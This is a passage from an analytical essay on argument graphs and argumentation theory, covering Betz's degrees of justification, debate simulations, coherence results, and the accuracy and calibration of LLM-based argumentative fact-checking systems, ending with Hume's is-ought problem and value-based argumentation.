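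*Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) uses an objection to continental drift to illustrate an attack. The objection is that a satisfactory explanation of how mountains form needs a physical mechanism, and none exists for drifting continents. Geologists pressed this objection in the early twentieth century, and supporters of drift had no good reply for decades. A careful graph made in 1930 would have represented the debate accurately and given drift a low score, even though the continents were moving.

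A more basic problem with structural sufficiency, the yes-or-no test from GRASP, is that two statements can both pass when they can't both be true. Suppose one witness says that the burglar left in a red car, another says that he left in a blue one, and each statement attacks the other. Every attacker is itself attacked, so both statements pass, even though at least one is false and both may be. Dung's grounded extension is stricter and accepts neither.

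Argumentation theorists have long debated a similar question. Pragma-dialectics, a school that began in Amsterdam, judges a discussion by whether the participants follow ten rules. Siegel and Biro object that a conclusion can meet the school's standards and still be unreasonable to believe, because the disputants choose their own starting points. For example, two people who trust horoscopes could follow all ten rules while using horoscopes to choose the best day for an operation. Botting defends the school, arguing that its rules lead towards truth, so a standpoint that everyone in the dispute accepts without qualification will generally be sound. A later defence, *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized*, depends on arguers being able to appeal to the evidence of their senses.

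Surviving attack seems to be evidence that a claim is true mainly when the attacks include checks against what actually happens. Two believers in horoscopes might never have a reason to change their minds if they only argued about the meaning of Saturn, but keeping records of how operations turned out would eventually give them one.

### Counting the positions a debate leaves open

So far the arguments have been points without any content. Gregor Betz, a philosopher in Karlsruhe, models each argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Including this content gives structure a better chance of carrying information about truth. An argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises, and supports it if its conclusion is equivalent to one of them. Betz calls a collection of such arguments a dialectical structure.

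A complete position marks every sentence in the debate as true or false. It is coherent if equivalent sentences get the same value, contradictory sentences get opposite values, and no argument has true premises and a false conclusion. Betz (2011), in *On degrees of justification*, then defines how well justified a thesis is:

degree of justification = (number of coherent complete positions on which the thesis is true) / (number of coherent complete positions)

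Take three sentences: last winter's study found that milk eases coughs (*s*), the study's finding is right (*r*), and milk eases coughs (*m*). There are eight ways, or positions, to mark them as true or false. *m* is true in four, so its degree of justification starts at 0.5. The argument "*s* and *r*, therefore *m*" rules out the position in which *s* and *r* are true and *m* is false. That leaves *m* true in four of seven, or 0.57. Then someone argues that the study was only about honey (*h*), and therefore didn't find anything about milk. Four sentences give sixteen positions. The two arguments leave eleven of them, and *m* is true in six, so its degree of justification drops to 0.55. Support therefore raises the degree and attack lowers it, as one would want.

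Betz shows that these degrees follow the rules of probability, but they aren't estimates of how often such claims come true, because every coherent position counts equally, however implausible. If everyone accepts *s* and *r* as background knowledge, *m* is true on every remaining position and its degree is 1. The truth of *m* then follows from the premises through the argument's structure, but somebody had to establish those premises first.

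Betz's *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* extends this to degrees of belief by treating arguments as limits on how strongly a person can believe several claims at once. If *s* and *r* together entail *m*, someone who is 90% sure of each premise must be at least 80% sure of *m*, but someone who is only 50% sure of each can coherently give *m* any probability.

According to Betz, the reason to believe a thesis with a high degree of justification is that it is robust. One can combine it with many different views about everything else, so later arguments are less likely to make one's position incoherent. Robustness is a sensible aim in a long controversy, but a thesis can also be robust because it commits its holder to very little.

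*Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism* (Betz 2011) gives an example in which two rival hypotheses compete to explain two facts. One explains both facts simply, while the other explains only one, and in a complicated way. Before anyone accepts the facts as true, the better explanation has the lower degree of justification, 0.19 against 0.48, because everything a hypothesis predicts is also a possible argument against it. Betz notes that this is partly an artefact of such a small example and would disappear if the graph included enough of the wider debate. Once the two facts are fixed as true, the order reverses, with 0.44 for the better explanation and 0.33 for its rival.

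Betz adds in a footnote that computer simulations of debates suggest a more direct connection, in which robust positions also tend to be closer to the truth. If this is correct, Betz says, it would strengthen the case for robustness. In the book *Debate Dynamics* (2013), Betz uses such simulations to study whether exchanging arguments brings opponents closer to the truth.

### When more argument helps

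What a simulation can show about truth depends on which arguments its agents are allowed to make. In Kopecky's simulations, which use Betz's theory, every agent accepts every argument as valid, and they disagree only about premises and conclusions. But a valid argument can have a false conclusion. If somebody sees a few yellow ducks on a pond and adds the premise that the rest are like them, it follows that all the ducks are yellow, but there may still be a brown one behind the reeds. When the agents argued only from their own beliefs, the group polarised, even though every agent was reasoning properly. Polarisation fell when they took other agents' beliefs into account. Opposed camps can't both be right about the sentences they disagree on, so surviving every argument in such a debate doesn't guarantee that either camp is right.

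In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), Handfield, Garcia and colleagues adapt Betz's framework to two debaters. A position marks each proposition as true or false, so three propositions give eight positions, and the model picks one at random as the truth. The argument "p, therefore q" eliminates every position on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is eliminated moves to a remaining one that changes as few of their beliefs as possible. The measure of success is the average share of the debaters' beliefs that are true.

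In the basic version, debaters use only arguments that don't rule out the true position, and the average share of true beliefs then rises as the debate goes on. The pairs that do best usually include a "bold" debater, whose arguments always force somebody with false beliefs to change their mind. But an individual step can still leave a debater with fewer true beliefs. Suppose all three propositions are true and a debater accepts the first two but rejects the third. The argument "the first two, therefore the third" rules out this combination of beliefs, but it doesn't establish which belief she should change. She can accept the third proposition or make an equally small change by rejecting one of the first two, which leaves her with one true belief instead of two.

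The picture changes when debaters sometimes accept a bad argument. Suppose a woman believes three things, all of them true: she read an article in January, it was about milk, and milk eases coughs. Then:

1. Somebody argues wrongly that if she read it in January, it can't have been about milk. She accepts this, which eliminates the true position, and gives up the belief that the article was about milk. She has two true beliefs left.
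2. Somebody else argues, correctly this time, that if she read it in January, it was about milk. The smallest change that satisfies both arguments is to stop believing that she read it in January. She has one true belief left.

The second argument was sound advice, but it moved her further from the truth because the first had already misled her. In the simulations, once an invalid argument has ruled out the truth, additional arguments can lead debaters away from it. In long debates with errors, less argumentative pairs overtake the more argumentative pairs that do best without errors. Handfield and colleagues explain that a stalemate can be valuable here because debaters who stop arguing no longer risk losing the truth.

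This is a serious problem for the idea that a longer debate is a better test, though the model is stricter than an argument graph. It uses classical logic, so a position that disappears never comes back. In Dung's framework, somebody can attack the bad argument about January and restore what it defeated. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and if nobody does, the bad argument still counts as accepted.

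The model also suggests why serious objections may be missing. Its debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. If debates usually last several rounds and debaters will accept at most about four changes of mind to gain one more true belief, it can be stable for both to refuse to argue, because neither would gain by being the only one to start. They then keep their random starting beliefs, half of which are true on average. If they value truth much more, both argue boldly. But in some settings, Handfield and colleagues found that valuing truth more made the group's beliefs less accurate, because debaters more often chose strategies that frustrated each other.

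### When statements fit together

People often trust a story because its parts fit together, and an argument graph with many supports looks like such a story. Philosophers call this fit "coherence" and have worked out fairly precisely when it makes a story more likely to be true.

The simplest case is agreement. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a witness affirms it with 60% probability if it is true and 40% if it is false. One such witness raises the claim's probability to 60%, and three independent witnesses who agree raise it to about 77%. If two of the three only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 60%. If witnesses are just as likely to affirm falsehoods as truths, even a thousand of them add nothing. So agreement helps when the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable, but a support arrow doesn't show whether either condition holds.

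One might hope that under good conditions, at least, a more coherent story is always more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure ranking every story by coherence can deliver this. Take two stories of three statements each, with a separate, independent source for every statement. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three statements are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the probability that a source affirms a false statement, divided by the probability that it affirms a true one. After all three sources have spoken, the probability that the whole story is true is:

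a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Both stories start with a 20% chance of being entirely true. Story A has an 80% chance of containing exactly two false statements (a₂ = 0.8). Story B has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false statement and a 60% chance of containing three.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources (x = 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Weaker sources (x = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.53 |

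Whichever story we call more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) and stressed that agreement between reports supports a claim only if the reports are independent and individually credible.

Bovens and Hartmann themselves point out that for some pairs of stories, one ranks higher at every level of reliability, so a partial ranking is still possible. Staffan Angere, in *Coherence as a Heuristic* (2008), accepts the theorems but argues that several coherence measures still pick out the more probable story often enough to be useful as a rule of thumb. Michael Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), rejects some of the theorems' assumptions and describes conditions in which two sources can raise a claim's probability by agreeing, even if neither would be credible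 alone. Angere's reply seems the most useful for somebody reading an argument graph, who needs only a rule of thumb, but she would still have to find out whether three supporting arguments come from three studies or from one newspaper article.

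## Argument strength tested against checked facts

Some systems judge whether a claim is true by whether its strength passes a cut-off, usually 0.5. Researchers test these systems on claims with known answers, so we can compare their accuracy with that of a language model asked directly.

### From strength to verdict

The system of Freedman and colleagues, called ArgLLM, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt tells it to skip a side if it has no convincing argument for that side. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these two, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
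2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, considering both its accuracy and how well it supports or attacks its target. The ratings become base scores. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a rating of its own.
3. DF-QuAD combines the base scores into a strength for the claim.
4. If the strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "True". Otherwise it is "False".

Nobody looks anything up in these steps. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the task, and they didn't test other cut-offs.

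One published example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, scored 0.85. The attacking argument, which mentions a lack of precise historical records, scored 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD raises it to 0.575. The published strength is 0.75, which would require a starting score of about 0.71. Most of the increase above 0.5 therefore seems to come from the model's rating of the claim rather than from the arguments.

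The test results fit this reading. Freedman and colleagues tried 22 combinations of language model and dataset. With one argument on each side, accuracy was higher in 21 of them when the model rated the claim than when the claim was given a neutral 0.5. On claims from medical exams, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. ArgLLM scored 83% when the model rated the claim and 74% with the neutral rating. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would have scored 50%.

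ArgLLM's verdicts are clearly better than chance, and when the claim itself is rated, they are often about as good as direct answers. But that version uses the direct answer as one of its inputs.

### Adding evidence, models and training

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's own arguments with passages from documents. A search program fetches the five or ten passages that best match the claim. A language model marks each one as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. Every base score is 0.5, the quadratic energy rule computes the strengths, and a claim with a strength of 0.5 or above counts as true. If no passage is relevant, the system uses the language model's own answer.

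With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG was right about 89.8% of public-health claims. The same model scored 83.8% without any passages and 67.0% when it read the passages and answered in the usual way. On political claims, with evidence from Reddit, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, compared with 72.5% for the model without passages and 71.6% for the model using them in the usual way. This is strong evidence that a graph can help a model when misleading passages would otherwise confuse it.

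Repeated sources are a problem here too, because every passage starts at 0.5. If nothing contradicts them, three Reddit posts that spread the same rumour raise a claim from 0.5 to about 0.85, or higher if the model marks them as supporting one another.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges arguments written by three small language models into one graph. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rates the arguments for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. In one example, it gave two obviously invented arguments only 0.05 each. The best version scored 83.7% on claims about common misconceptions, 80.4% on claims that need several steps of reasoning, and 73.3% on medical claims, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. Here, too, having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments made a large difference, raising accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average.

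In *ART* (2026), Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues have a judge model compare each supporting argument with each attacking one and pick the more persuasive. A statistical model then converts the wins and losses into scores, much as chess players are rated. The system averages these scores with the judge's ordinary ratings and applies a version of DF-QuAD. It therefore uses the persuasiveness of the arguments to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

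ART often did better than direct answers from the small models that wrote its arguments. But the judge in those tests was a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the fairer comparison is with asking the judge directly:

| | Best ART result | Asking the judge directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Multi-step claims | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 80.6% | 81.6% |

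The large model was more accurate without the tournament. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the additional arguments can add noise on larger models. Apart from accuracy, they value ART because a user can trace a verdict back to particular arguments.

Inference-time argumentation, the method in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trains a model to assign better base scores. Training adjusts these scores to move the claim's strength toward 1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false, and 0.5 if the answer is uncertain. In use, the method labels a claim "False" if its strength is at most 1/3, "True" if it is at least 2/3, and "Uncertain" otherwise.

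On a test with equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims, the best trained version scored 67.7%, compared with 58.5% for untrained ratings and 65.9% for the best direct method. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, it was slightly behind, with 47.1% against 48.5%. The AVeriTeC figures average the accuracy on each of the three kinds of claim, so guessing would give about 33%. All the systems used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and none looked up evidence.

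Training for correct verdicts also changed what the base scores measured, and at least in this experiment, the scores that were best for judging claims were not the best for judging arguments. The researchers checked whether the scores matched the known order of quality in sets of arguments. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, untrained ratings reached 0.88, while the version with the best verdicts on the balanced test reached 0.71. When the researchers also trained that version to follow the order, agreement rose to 0.92, but accuracy on the balanced test fell to 58.4%.

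### The November 2026 comparison

Han and colleagues tested several of these methods with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on two kinds of task. The results mean different things for each kind.

The first kind was predicting the outcome of debates. The 2,186 yes-or-no questions included whether a forum reply changed someone's mind, which side won a debate, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article. ArgLLM got 65.7% right with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, while asking the language model directly got 74.4%. Without the Wikipedia questions, which were easy for every method, ArgLLM scored about 59% and the direct answer about 68%.

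These questions have correct answers, but the answers are about what people decided. In a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour gained 19 percentage points of audience support and the other side lost 4. The side in favour therefore won, and it would have won even if everything it said about drugs was false. A system could predict audience reactions well enough to get every such debate right without having any accurate information about drugs.

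The second kind of task was fact-checking. Here each method started from the same list of retrieved passages. Han and colleagues also tested a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. With ten passages, the results were:

| | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Language model with passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
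| Decision model with passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |

On AVeriTeC, the ArgRAG variants scored between 62% and 69%, while direct answers from the same evidence scored between 76.5% and 80%. In some of the variants, a model set the base scores and arrow weights, so the uniform 0.5 can't explain the whole gap.

This seems to contradict the results from Zhu and colleagues, where ArgRAG won easily. The datasets differ, but I think the language models are the more likely explanation.

 

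In the 2025 tests, reading the passages made GPT-4.1-mini much worse at judging health claims, so a graph had a lot of room to improve the results. In the 2026 tests, reading them made DeepSeek-V4-Flash ten points better on AVeriTeC. A model that can handle conflicting passages on its own gains less from a formula that treats them all equally.

### When the graph does help

Han and colleagues also built two methods of their own, which did beat direct answers. In the method for debates, a language model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each actual speaker, then rates separately how good each argument is and how strongly it bears on its target. The decision model's direct answer sets the claim's base score, and DF-QuAD combines this with the ratings to calculate a final score. This method scored 78.41%, compared with 76.99% for the decision model alone, a gain of about 31 questions out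 of 2,186.

When Han and colleagues replaced the decision model's answer with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%. Merging the two separate ratings into one lowered it to 76.72% when done alone, and making both changes lowered it to 72.37%. The graph improved a good answer but couldn't replace it.

Some of the accuracy came from the formula itself, a fixed rule that combined good inputs better than a language model did. Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, arrows, ratings and starting answer, and asked it to decide. It scored 75.07%, over three points less than DF-QuAD.

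The debate about drugs in sport illustrates the rule. The decision model gave the side in favour a 0.385 chance of winning. Two of the rebuttals in the graph questioned whether the other side's emotional stories would win over undecided listeners. These rebuttals raised the claim's strength from 0.492 to 0.526, just enough for the correct prediction.

For fact-checking, the second method uses the graph to sort the evidence. A decision model rates the credibility of each passage. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and the program computes Dung's grounded extension to determine which passages to accept. A language model then receives all the passages, their credibility ratings and the list of accepted passages, and gives the answer.

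One test question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the text of the same report said that the man tore his oesophagus by vomiting. A language model that only read the passages answered "Yes". Another model had rated the text's credibility at 0.62 and the headline's at 0.40, so the text defeated the headline in the graph, and the first model then correctly answered "No". With the two ratings swapped, the headline would have defeated the text, so the result depended on the other model's judgement of the content.

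On CONFACT, the method scored 80.3% with ten passages, compared with 78.2% for the language model without the additional labels. Adding only the credibility ratings gave 78.5%. Adding only the list of accepted passages gave 76.7%, which is worse than adding no labels.

The graph accepted every passage, and so added nothing, for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 93.5% in DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore tried using their method only when the graph rejected at least one passage. This version scored 80.5% on AVeriTeC, compared with 80.0% for the decision model. The reported percentages suggest a test set of about 200 claims, so the difference is probably one claim.

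### Does 0.8 mean an 80% chance?

A system can give good verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 even if its scores are poor estimates of probability. Scores are calibrated if they match how often claims are true, so that about 80% of claims scoring 0.8 are true. A user who reads 0.8 as "probably true" needs the scores to be calibrated, and accuracy figures don't show whether they are.

DF-QuAD's numbers are correct probabilities under certain conditions. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.8. The formula gives 0.9. This is the right probability if the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, proves the claim when it is sound, and leaves the claim at 50% when it isn't:

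0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The formula gives 0.98 for two such arguments, which is right if they are independent. If both come from the same newspaper article, they are either both sound or both unsound, and the correct figure is still 0.9. Most arguments also don't prove their conclusions even when they are sound. The formula therefore tends to give too high a strength to a claim supported by several overlapping, inconclusive arguments.

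Training can bring a claim's strength closer to the right answer. Inference-time argumentation trains the base scores by minimising the squared difference between the two. This rewards calibrated numbers, because the average squared error is smallest when the strength equals the average answer. But uncertain claims count as 0.5 in training, so a strength of 0.5 can mean that half of such claims are true or that nobody knows. The method also trains the model that writes the arguments, but gives it full reward for any strength on the correct side of the cut-off, so a true claim earns the same reward at 0.67 as at 0.99.

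Wadhwa and colleagues call one stage of ART "strength calibration", but they use the term for adjusting the ratings to reflect wins and losses. They found that ART's final scores lie further from 0.5 than ArgLLM's, and they call ART's scores more decisive. More decisive scores are better only if the system is right often enough to justify them. A system that scored every claim either 0.01 or 0.99 but was right only 70% of the time would be badly overconfident.

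Zhou and colleagues came closer to the question in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025). They compared several ways of getting a model's confidence in its arguments and found that asking the model for a number worked better than much more complicated methods. But they judged the methods mainly by whether ArgLLM then gave correct verdicts, which is again a test of accuracy.

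Han and colleagues looked at debate questions where the decision model was at least 80% confident in its answer, for or against. Adding the graph corrected 25 errors in this group and introduced 33 new ones. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the gains came from questions on which the decision model was less sure. When the graph overturns a confident answer, the new answer is not obviously more trustworthy than the original.

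### Checking the facts behind an argument

If strength doesn't establish the facts, somebody can check them separately. Misra and colleagues recommend combining GRASP with factual verification, expert knowledge and human review. A check has four steps:

1. Split the argument into statements that one can check individually.
2. Look for evidence on each statement outside the debate.
3. Record a finding for each one, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence", along with the source and its date.
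4. Enter the findings into the graph and compute the scores again.

The argument about blockchain voting, which all six judges placed in GRASP's top three out of 40, is a good one to check. A blockchain is a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards. The argument contains at least three checkable claims: that pilot programmes for blockchain voting exist, that they already support complex voting rules, and that the platforms are secure. Its conclusion, that such platforms could give young people's votes more weight, is a prediction that depends on these claims. The argument includes no sources, so a checker has to find the evidence for each claim.

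The first statement is true. In 2018, West Virginia let some voters abroad vote with Voatz, a blockchain-based phone app, and 144 did.

The second claim is harder to judge. West Virginia's election gave everyone one equal vote, so it isn't an example of complex rules. Some cryptocurrency projects do weight votes by how many coins each person holds, but those votes are not public elections with secret ballots. "Not enough evidence" seems the fairest finding, unless someone can identify the pilots in question.

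The third conflicts with what election-security experts have found. In *Securing the Vote* (2018), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that blockchains do little to solve the basic security problems of elections and introduce new ones. A blockchain can protect a vote once it is recorded, but it can't stop malicious software on a phone from changing the vote first. In 2020, researchers at MIT reported that attackers could alter or expose votes cast through the Voatz app. That year, US agencies including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rated returning ballots over the internet as high-risk, even with safeguards.

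This finding took a few searches, and it should change how one sees the argument. But because GRASP has no base score to lower, a finding in a separate document doesn't affect the argument's score. For the finding to count, the user has to remove the argument or add the finding to the graph as an attack.

GRASP counts a decisive refutation as one attack among many, and its weight can't exceed 1. By one judge's ratings, the attacks on the blockchain argument added up to about 2.9, so a new attack at full strength would raise the total to about 3.9. In another debate, an argument for requiring search warrants faced a total of about 4.2, and five of the six judges still ranked it first. Totals from different debates aren't strictly comparable, but these suggest that an argument could remain near the top even after an attack exposes its false premise.

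The four-argument example from Misra and colleagues, in its milk version, makes the difference between these options visible. The top-ranked argument there was the objection that last winter's study was about honey. Suppose somebody finds the study and it was about milk after all. The scores then depend on what the user does with this finding:

| | Milk claim | Missing studies | Winter study | Honey objection |
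|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only makes a note of it | 0.839 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| Adds it as a full-strength attack | 0.976 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Removes the honey objection | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | – |

In the first row, an objection the user knows to be false is still the strongest argument in the debate. In the second, it keeps half its score and still slightly lowers the milk claim's score. Only removing the objection ends its influence, and doing so raises the milk claim's score from 0.839 to 1.0. Even then, the user has learned only that one objection was mistaken.

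Deleting an argument can also remove too much. The blockchain argument contains a true statement, a doubtful one and a false one, so a user who deletes it loses the true one as well. It would be better to split the argument in the graph too, so that each finding applies only to the statement it concerns.

Systems with base scores make this step easier. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, ArgRAG accepts a claim that has two supporting studies and one contradicting study, all starting at 0.5. A user who examines the studies might lower one of the supporting ones to 0.1 and raise the contradicting one to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, and the verdict changes to "False". The user still has to decide whether to give a weak study 0.1 or 0.3, and that choice can determine the verdict when the claim's strength is near the midpoint.

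### How reliable automated checks are

Checking every argument by hand is slow. A debate with 40 arguments and three checkable statements in each would need 120 searches, so people will want to automate the work. Han and colleagues' results give an idea of how well automated checking worked in late 2026. Their best scores were 80.3% on CONFACT, 80.5% on AVeriTeC and 87.5% on DeepFact-Bench. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with step-by-step thinking switched off, and the strongest models then would probably have done better.

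An accuracy of 80% is useful for deciding what to look at first, but it is low for a safeguard. If an argument rests on three statements and each check independently has an 80% chance of being right, all three checks are right only 51% of the time. If each check is 87.5% accurate, that rises to 67%.

These tests are also easier than the real task because every claim has a yes-or-no answer. A checker of the blockchain argument also needs a third answer, "not enough evidence", or it will have to call the statement about complex voting rules true or false. Adding that answer makes the task considerably harder. The best AVeriTeC score in the study of inference-time argumentation was 48.5%, although that was from a small model working without evidence.

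Retrieving passages doesn't guarantee a better answer either. On CONFACT, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse with ten retrieved passages than with none. This could happen if the search returns the headline about the burned oesophagus before the text that corrects it. An automated finding is therefore most useful when it includes the passage behind it, so that a person can check whether the source supports it.

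A language model that invents a pilot programme may well repeat the mistake if it then rates the argument's accuracy from memory. Wadhwa and colleagues use a separate judge partly for this reason, but a second model can share the mistake, as GRASP's judges can. A record of who voted in West Virginia, and under which rules, provides a check that doesn't depend on what either model learned.

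## Argument strength and what ought to be done

Suppose everything in the argument about blockchain voting is true: the pilot programmes exist, they handle complex voting rules, and the platforms are secure. It would still be an open question whether a 20-year-old's vote should count for more than her grandmother's. Secure software would make the policy easier to carry out even if the policy were bad.

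The factual claims behind a high-scoring argument may be false, and even if they are true, the argument may recommend the wrong thing.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then suddenly start telling people what they ought to do. He wanted them to give a reason for this step, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" as a deduction.

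The most common twentieth-century reading of Hume is that nobody can validly infer an "ought" from purely factual premises. "Detaining this man would prevent an attack" doesn't entail that the police ought to detain him. The conclusion would follow if one added the premise that the police ought to do whatever prevents attacks. But that premise would also justify detaining his children to put pressure on him, so most people would want a weaker one.

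The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that some interpreters think Hume meant only that people can't discover right and wrong by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, someone who already has moral concepts can draw some moral conclusions from facts. The passage doesn't show on either reading that facts are irrelevant to what people should do. For example, if detaining the man wouldn't prevent anything, the main reason for detaining him is gone.

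Hume's point allows for good moral arguments inside a graph, since an argument can include a premise about what people ought to do. But "this proposal scored 0.9" is a factual statement about the graph. To conclude from it that the government ought to adopt the proposal, a user needs a further premise, such as "governments ought to adopt proposals that withstand the recorded objections". Someone could sensibly believe this, but it is a moral claim about how to make decisions, and no scoring formula can establish it.

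### Embryos and national advantage

One motion in the GRASP study was to allow gene editing of embryos for non-medical traits, such as height or eye colour. The language model Grok 4 argued in favour, claiming that governments which permit such editing encourage research, and that this makes their country a scientific leader and increases its geopolitical influence. Under GRASP, four of the six judge models ranked this argument first out of 40 and the other two ranked it second. When judges ranked the arguments directly, they placed it between 14th and 38th.

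To see what the ranking leaves open, it helps to write the argument out in full. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, give a standard form for arguments about what to do: in certain circumstances, we should perform an action, to reach new circumstances, which achieve a goal, which promotes a value. Here that gives:

- Circumstances: countries compete in biotechnology.
- Action: allow the editing of embryos for non-medical traits.
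- New circumstances: scientists do more research in the country.
- Goal: the country leads the world in the field.
- Value: national influence.

Grok 4's argument assumes that national influence is a good enough reason to edit embryos. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions for arguments of this form. Many are factual, such as whether the action would have the stated consequences. Three of the 17 seem especially hard to answer for this argument.

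One question to ask about an argument for an action is whether other people could prevent the intended result. A country might allow embryo editing to get ahead of its rivals, but they can't all be ahead if the rivals allow it too. Another question is whether the action harms some other value. Parents with money might buy advantages for their children that other families can't afford. A third is whether the value being promoted is legitimate. National influence is an ordinary aim in trade policy, but many people would object to a state that encouraged changes to its future citizens in order to impress its rivals. A defender could reply that states already design school curricula partly for economic reasons. The objector would then have to explain why genes are different, and biotechnology statistics couldn't settle that disagreement.

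The argument had 21 attackers by one judge's ratings, but their attacks averaged only 0.17. This is probably due in part to the judges' instructions, in which Misra and colleagues defined 1 as one argument directly contradicting or strongly refuting the other, and 0 as supporting the other or being unrelated to it. An objection about unfairness to poorer families gives a separate reason against the policy, which may matter more, without contradicting the claim about geopolitical influence. A judge model could reasonably rate the objection low, and the argument about influence would then rank highly because it appeals to a value that few of the others discuss.

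Misra and colleagues warn against treating a GRASP score as a measure of ethical correctness or societal desirability. A user could easily make that mistake in the embryo case, because a list headed by national influence looks like advice.

### One graph, two audiences

In everyday decisions, people often accept an objection and go ahead anyway. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who can't go on holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she keeps her old car and ignores the objection. Jeremy, who loves cars, agrees with her on all the facts but gives up the holiday.

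In 2003 Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extended Dung's framework to represent such cases. Each argument gets a value that it promotes, such as equality or enterprise in a dispute about taxes. An audience is a ranking of those values. Bench-Capon then distinguishes an attack from a successful attack, called a defeat:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

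An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. The program deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's method to the rest. If there is only one value, or nobody ranks the values, every attack succeeds, so the result is an ordinary Dung framework.

Bench-Capon gives factual arguments a special value, "fact", which every audience has to rank first. Otherwise someone who ranked safety first could reject evidence just because it was inconvenient, which he calls wishful thinking.

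Another motion in the GRASP study was to allow preventive detention for credible terrorism threats. This means holding people because the authorities expect them to commit a crime, rather than because a court has convicted them of one. Suppose the debate starts with two arguments:

- **Detain** (safety): the police should be able to hold a suspect before he acts, because this can save lives.
- **Don't detain** (liberty): the state should not lock up people who have committed no crime.

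They recommend opposite policies, so each attacks the other. Then somebody adds a third argument, **Backlash** (safety), which attacks Detain: detention without trial makes some people so angry that they join terrorist groups, and this costs more lives than it saves. Finally, somebody produces a **Finding** (fact) that attacks Backlash: recruitment did not rise in places that used such detention. The accepted arguments at each stage are:

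| Arguments in the graph | No ranking of values | Safety first | Liberty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain, Don't detain | none | Detain | Don't detain |
| The same, plus Backlash | Don't detain, Backlash | Don't detain, Backlash | Don't detain, Backlash |
| The same, plus Backlash and Finding | Finding | Detain, Finding | Don't detain, Finding |

In the first row, people who put safety first accept detention because the attack from liberty fails for them. People who put liberty first reject it because the attack from safety fails for them. Without a ranking of the two values, the grounded extension contains neither argument.

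The second row shows that people can agree about a policy without agreeing about values. Backlash appeals to safety, so its attack on Detain succeeds even with those who put safety first. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if all audiences accept it, regardless of how they rank the values. But the finding about recruitment removes Backlash, and the two audiences again reach opposite conclusions about the law, even though they have the same arguments and arrows and accept the same facts.

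A formula that ignores moral values will often still rank the two policies. With GRASP's main settings and every attack at full strength, Detain and Don't detain tie at 0.82 in the first graph. In the last graph, Don't detain scores 1.07 and Detain scores 0.81. Don't detain scores higher because Backlash still has a score of 0.5 after the finding refutes it and keeps weakening Detain, not because the program was set to rank liberty above safety. Both policies pass structural sufficiency, GRASP's yes-or-no test.

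An unweighted graph doesn't rank values, so somebody has to rank them before the graph can support either policy. Weights don't solve this by themselves. If a user gives the liberty argument a base score of 0.8 and the safety argument 0.5, she may do so because she prefers liberty, or just because she thinks the liberty argument is better written. Someone who later reads the final score can't tell which.

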